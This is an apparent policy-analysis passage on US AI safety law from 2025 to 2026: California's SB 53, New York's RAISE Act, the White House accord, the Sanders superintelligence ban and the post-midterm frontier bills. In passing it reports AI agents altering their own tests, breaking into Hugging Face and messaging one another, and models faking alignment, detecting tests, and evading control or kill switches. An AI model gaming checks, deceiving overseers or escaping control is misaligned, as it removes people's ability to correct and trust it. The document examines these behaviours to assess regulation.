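After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, discussed reward hacking, models that appear aligned in training but pursue other objectives later, and models that can detect when they are being tested. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

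SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

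The definition therefore covers a model that evades its developer's control if the result could be a disaster on that scale. The shopping-site agent that alters its tests would not qualify, and the Hugging Face break-in caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

Other parts of the law are closer to the difficulties that researchers describe. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also explain how they assess the risk that a model will circumvent oversight while they use it internally. These clauses are some of the best evidence that people who drafted the law understood the problem, because voters were not asking for them.

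The duties are much lighter than those in the vetoed bill:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers that have revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
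| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 describes misalignment more precisely than SB 1047 did, but requires less of developers. A company that catches its model deceiving it has to tell the state, but doesn't have to switch the model off unless its own safety plan requires it.

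The two bills had the same author and went to the same governor a year apart. Concern about AI had been rising slowly for years and probably did not change enough in that time to explain why one failed and the other passed. SB 53's lighter duties are a better explanation. Leading developers had already published their own safety plans, so SB 53 largely made an existing practice a legal duty, and Anthropic endorsed it. This looks like the third route, although the companies may have adopted the practice for reasons other than an expected law. The experts' report may also have persuaded Newsom.

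### Other states, and attempts to stop them

While California was working on SB 53, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). We can't infer senators' views on alignment from this vote, because the moratorium would also have blocked state laws on deepfakes and children's safety, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, spoke about protecting children and musicians.

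The White House tried again without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, nevertheless signed the RAISE Act the same month. The version the legislature passed in June would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and made the law similar to SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and a new state oversight office. It takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it presupposes that developers may lose control of a model, but mainly requires them to describe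 their precautions.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside checks. Large developers there will need independent compliance audits every year from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not necessarily whether those tests were realistic. The requirement doesn't presuppose that alignment is unsolved, because audits make sense if companies cut corners, even if alignment is easy.

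The same is true of independent oversight in California, where Newsom signed an executive order in September to speed up a law that calls for it (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state enacted several AI safety laws that autumn. But the clearest sign of how far Newsom had moved since his veto is a set of recommendations that are not yet law.

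As Wiblin describes them, the proposed rules would let the state order a model shut down in an emergency and limit how much computing power a company could use for AI research done by AI. Companies would also have to build kill switches that their own AI systems could not compromise. The kill switch requirement presupposes that alignment is unsolved, because a system that reliably did what its developers intended would not tamper with the switch. Wiblin campaigns for such rules and would go further on some points. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to continue with the plan.

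Newsom had several possible reasons to change his position. AI systems had become much more capable, and some had broken into real companies. He is also a potential presidential candidate, and the Los Angeles Times reported that several such candidates had "rushed" to publish AI proposals that September. The order of these events is known, but it doesn't show which of them influenced him.

### The White House accord and the bill to ban superintelligence

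The same events led President Trump and the heads of six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, while polls were finding that most Americans worried about AI and human survival. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord relies on the same idea that one British parliamentarian had expressed to ControlAI, that boards exist to prevent unacceptable risks.

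The accord also mentions alignment by name. The companies promised to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The second promise was an obvious one to ask for after the summer's break-ins.

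The accord therefore acknowledges that a model can do things nobody intended, but treats this as a fault that good controls will find and fix. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so a company could keep its promise with tests that its models can identify as tests.

Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). The same day, he ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. This may make public debate harder to follow, because researchers use "superintelligence" for something that does not yet exist. Under the new terminology, a proposal to ban superintelligence could sound like a proposal to ban chatbots.

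Senator Bernie Sanders had announced such a proposal on 3 September. He and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the ban covers systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments or can subvert shutdown commands.

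The influence of the Hugging Face break-in is unusually easy to see here. Sanders introduced the bill by quoting messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective", according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). His office listed similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The break-in gave him a better argument for a pause, but it can't fully explain his position, since NDTV describes his call for a pause as a repeated one.

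The bill assumes that nobody can currently make a superintelligence safe. Its ban depends on what a system can do, so officials would not have to judge the system's aims. A more optimistic provision would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, something researchers can't yet do reliably.

The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass. Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

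### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. That month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will help write bills and look into the causes of AI incidents.

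One bill shows how the politics shifted. By June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a framework for AI regulation that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not signed on to the rewritten bill.

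Two more bills had joined it by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations to test the models.

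The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, which comes close to making them pay for misalignment. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grew and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research.

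These limits would still be useful if tests proved misleading, because they would apply even to a model with a perfect record. By that standard, the SAFE AI Act accounts for the difficulty of alignment better than the other two. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

The timing only partly supports crediting voters with all this. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) appeared 16 days after the election, and legislators rarely plan a sweeping bill that quickly. Work on the SAFE AI Act had probably begun earlier, and Trahan's bill dates from the summer. The election more plausibly explains the decision to leave stronger state laws alone, but the break-ins and the companies' own requests for regulation in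 the months before it pushed in the same direction.

None of the bills can become law on Democratic votes alone. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if no Democrat defected, they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects 60 votes to be possible but thinks overriding a veto would be hard at today's level of concern.

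Meanwhile, the companies kept asking for rules. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

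The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, and proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

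Anthropic's delay could be an example of the third route, but a company that wants a law also has a reason to act as though the law already existed, because it can then show legislators that the rule is workable and ask them to impose it on competitors. In October, Anthropic was offering federal lawmakers its own bill. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes a Politico report that under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill's language resembled SB 53's and included models that evade their developers' control.

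Merchant calls this proposal "a bad joke". Its main weakness in dealing with misalignment is the word "imminent", because a model that behaves well until nobody is checking would not appear to pose an imminent risk until it was too late to block it.

The White House accord may also be less voluntary than it looked. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration did this in two months without an act of Congress, but this president or a later one could drop it just as easily.

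### Campaign money, China and voters' priorities

AI industry spending may not fully explain the lack of a federal law, because supporters of stricter rules also spent heavily on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by technology investors who want light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.

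Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. These win rates of 85 and 59 per cent are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its support also does not guarantee agreement. After it spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds in Florida, he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

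Leading the Future's best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The group spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat still warned other legislators. It also angered OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. In November, Scott Wiener won a House seat with Public First's help.

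This money came too late to explain the earlier decisions. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) dates the launch of Leading the Future to August 2025, almost a year after the veto of SB 1047. Ordinary lobbying is older and could have contributed to the veto, but it often fails. In May 2026, a trade association for technology companies asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The industry's advantage is probably greatest in Congress, where it only has to block a bill, while supporters must win over both houses and the president.

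Industry influence can also work in favour of regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. His complaint could be fair even if Amodei is right about the danger. Either way, the largest developers are asking for a law while some of their investors are paying to prevent one, so it is hard to argue that a single industry position has kept Congress from acting.

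Competition with China is a different kind of explanation, because it could persuade even legislators who understand alignment well. The argument is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei says he opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and that the United States could make a similar agreement with China. However, the China argument is a much weaker reason to reject audits or incident reports, since neither would slow a company down much.

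The low rank of AI among voters' priorities may explain more. Before the break-in, only 6 per cent of voters in Jain's survey ranked AI among their top two issues, and legislators can safely disappoint voters who will decide on other issues. The November exit polls seem to show a large change. In one of them, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

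But that question named the subject and let voters call any number of things crucial, so the two figures aren't comparable. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest driver of the vote. The question also combined AI with data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises anger over data centres, and successful Democrats in Texas and Ohio used voters' unease about them (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Someone angry about an electricity bill has good reason to vote against a data centre without having any opinion on alignment.

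Data centres are also the one subject voters could act on directly. Voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Those measures are the clearest case of public concern becoming law in these years, and voters didn't need to understand how AI systems learn to support them. The measures may slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but a company can train a misaligned model in any data centre it is still allowed to build.

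Researchers could use the next Congress to test how much voters' pressure matters. They could compare House members whose districts voted to restrict data centres with members of the same party from similar districts that had no such vote, and count how many in each group sponsor one of the three frontier bills. If the first group sponsored them more often, that would suggest anger about data centres also leads to laws on AI safety. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers left out members who had supported such laws before November.
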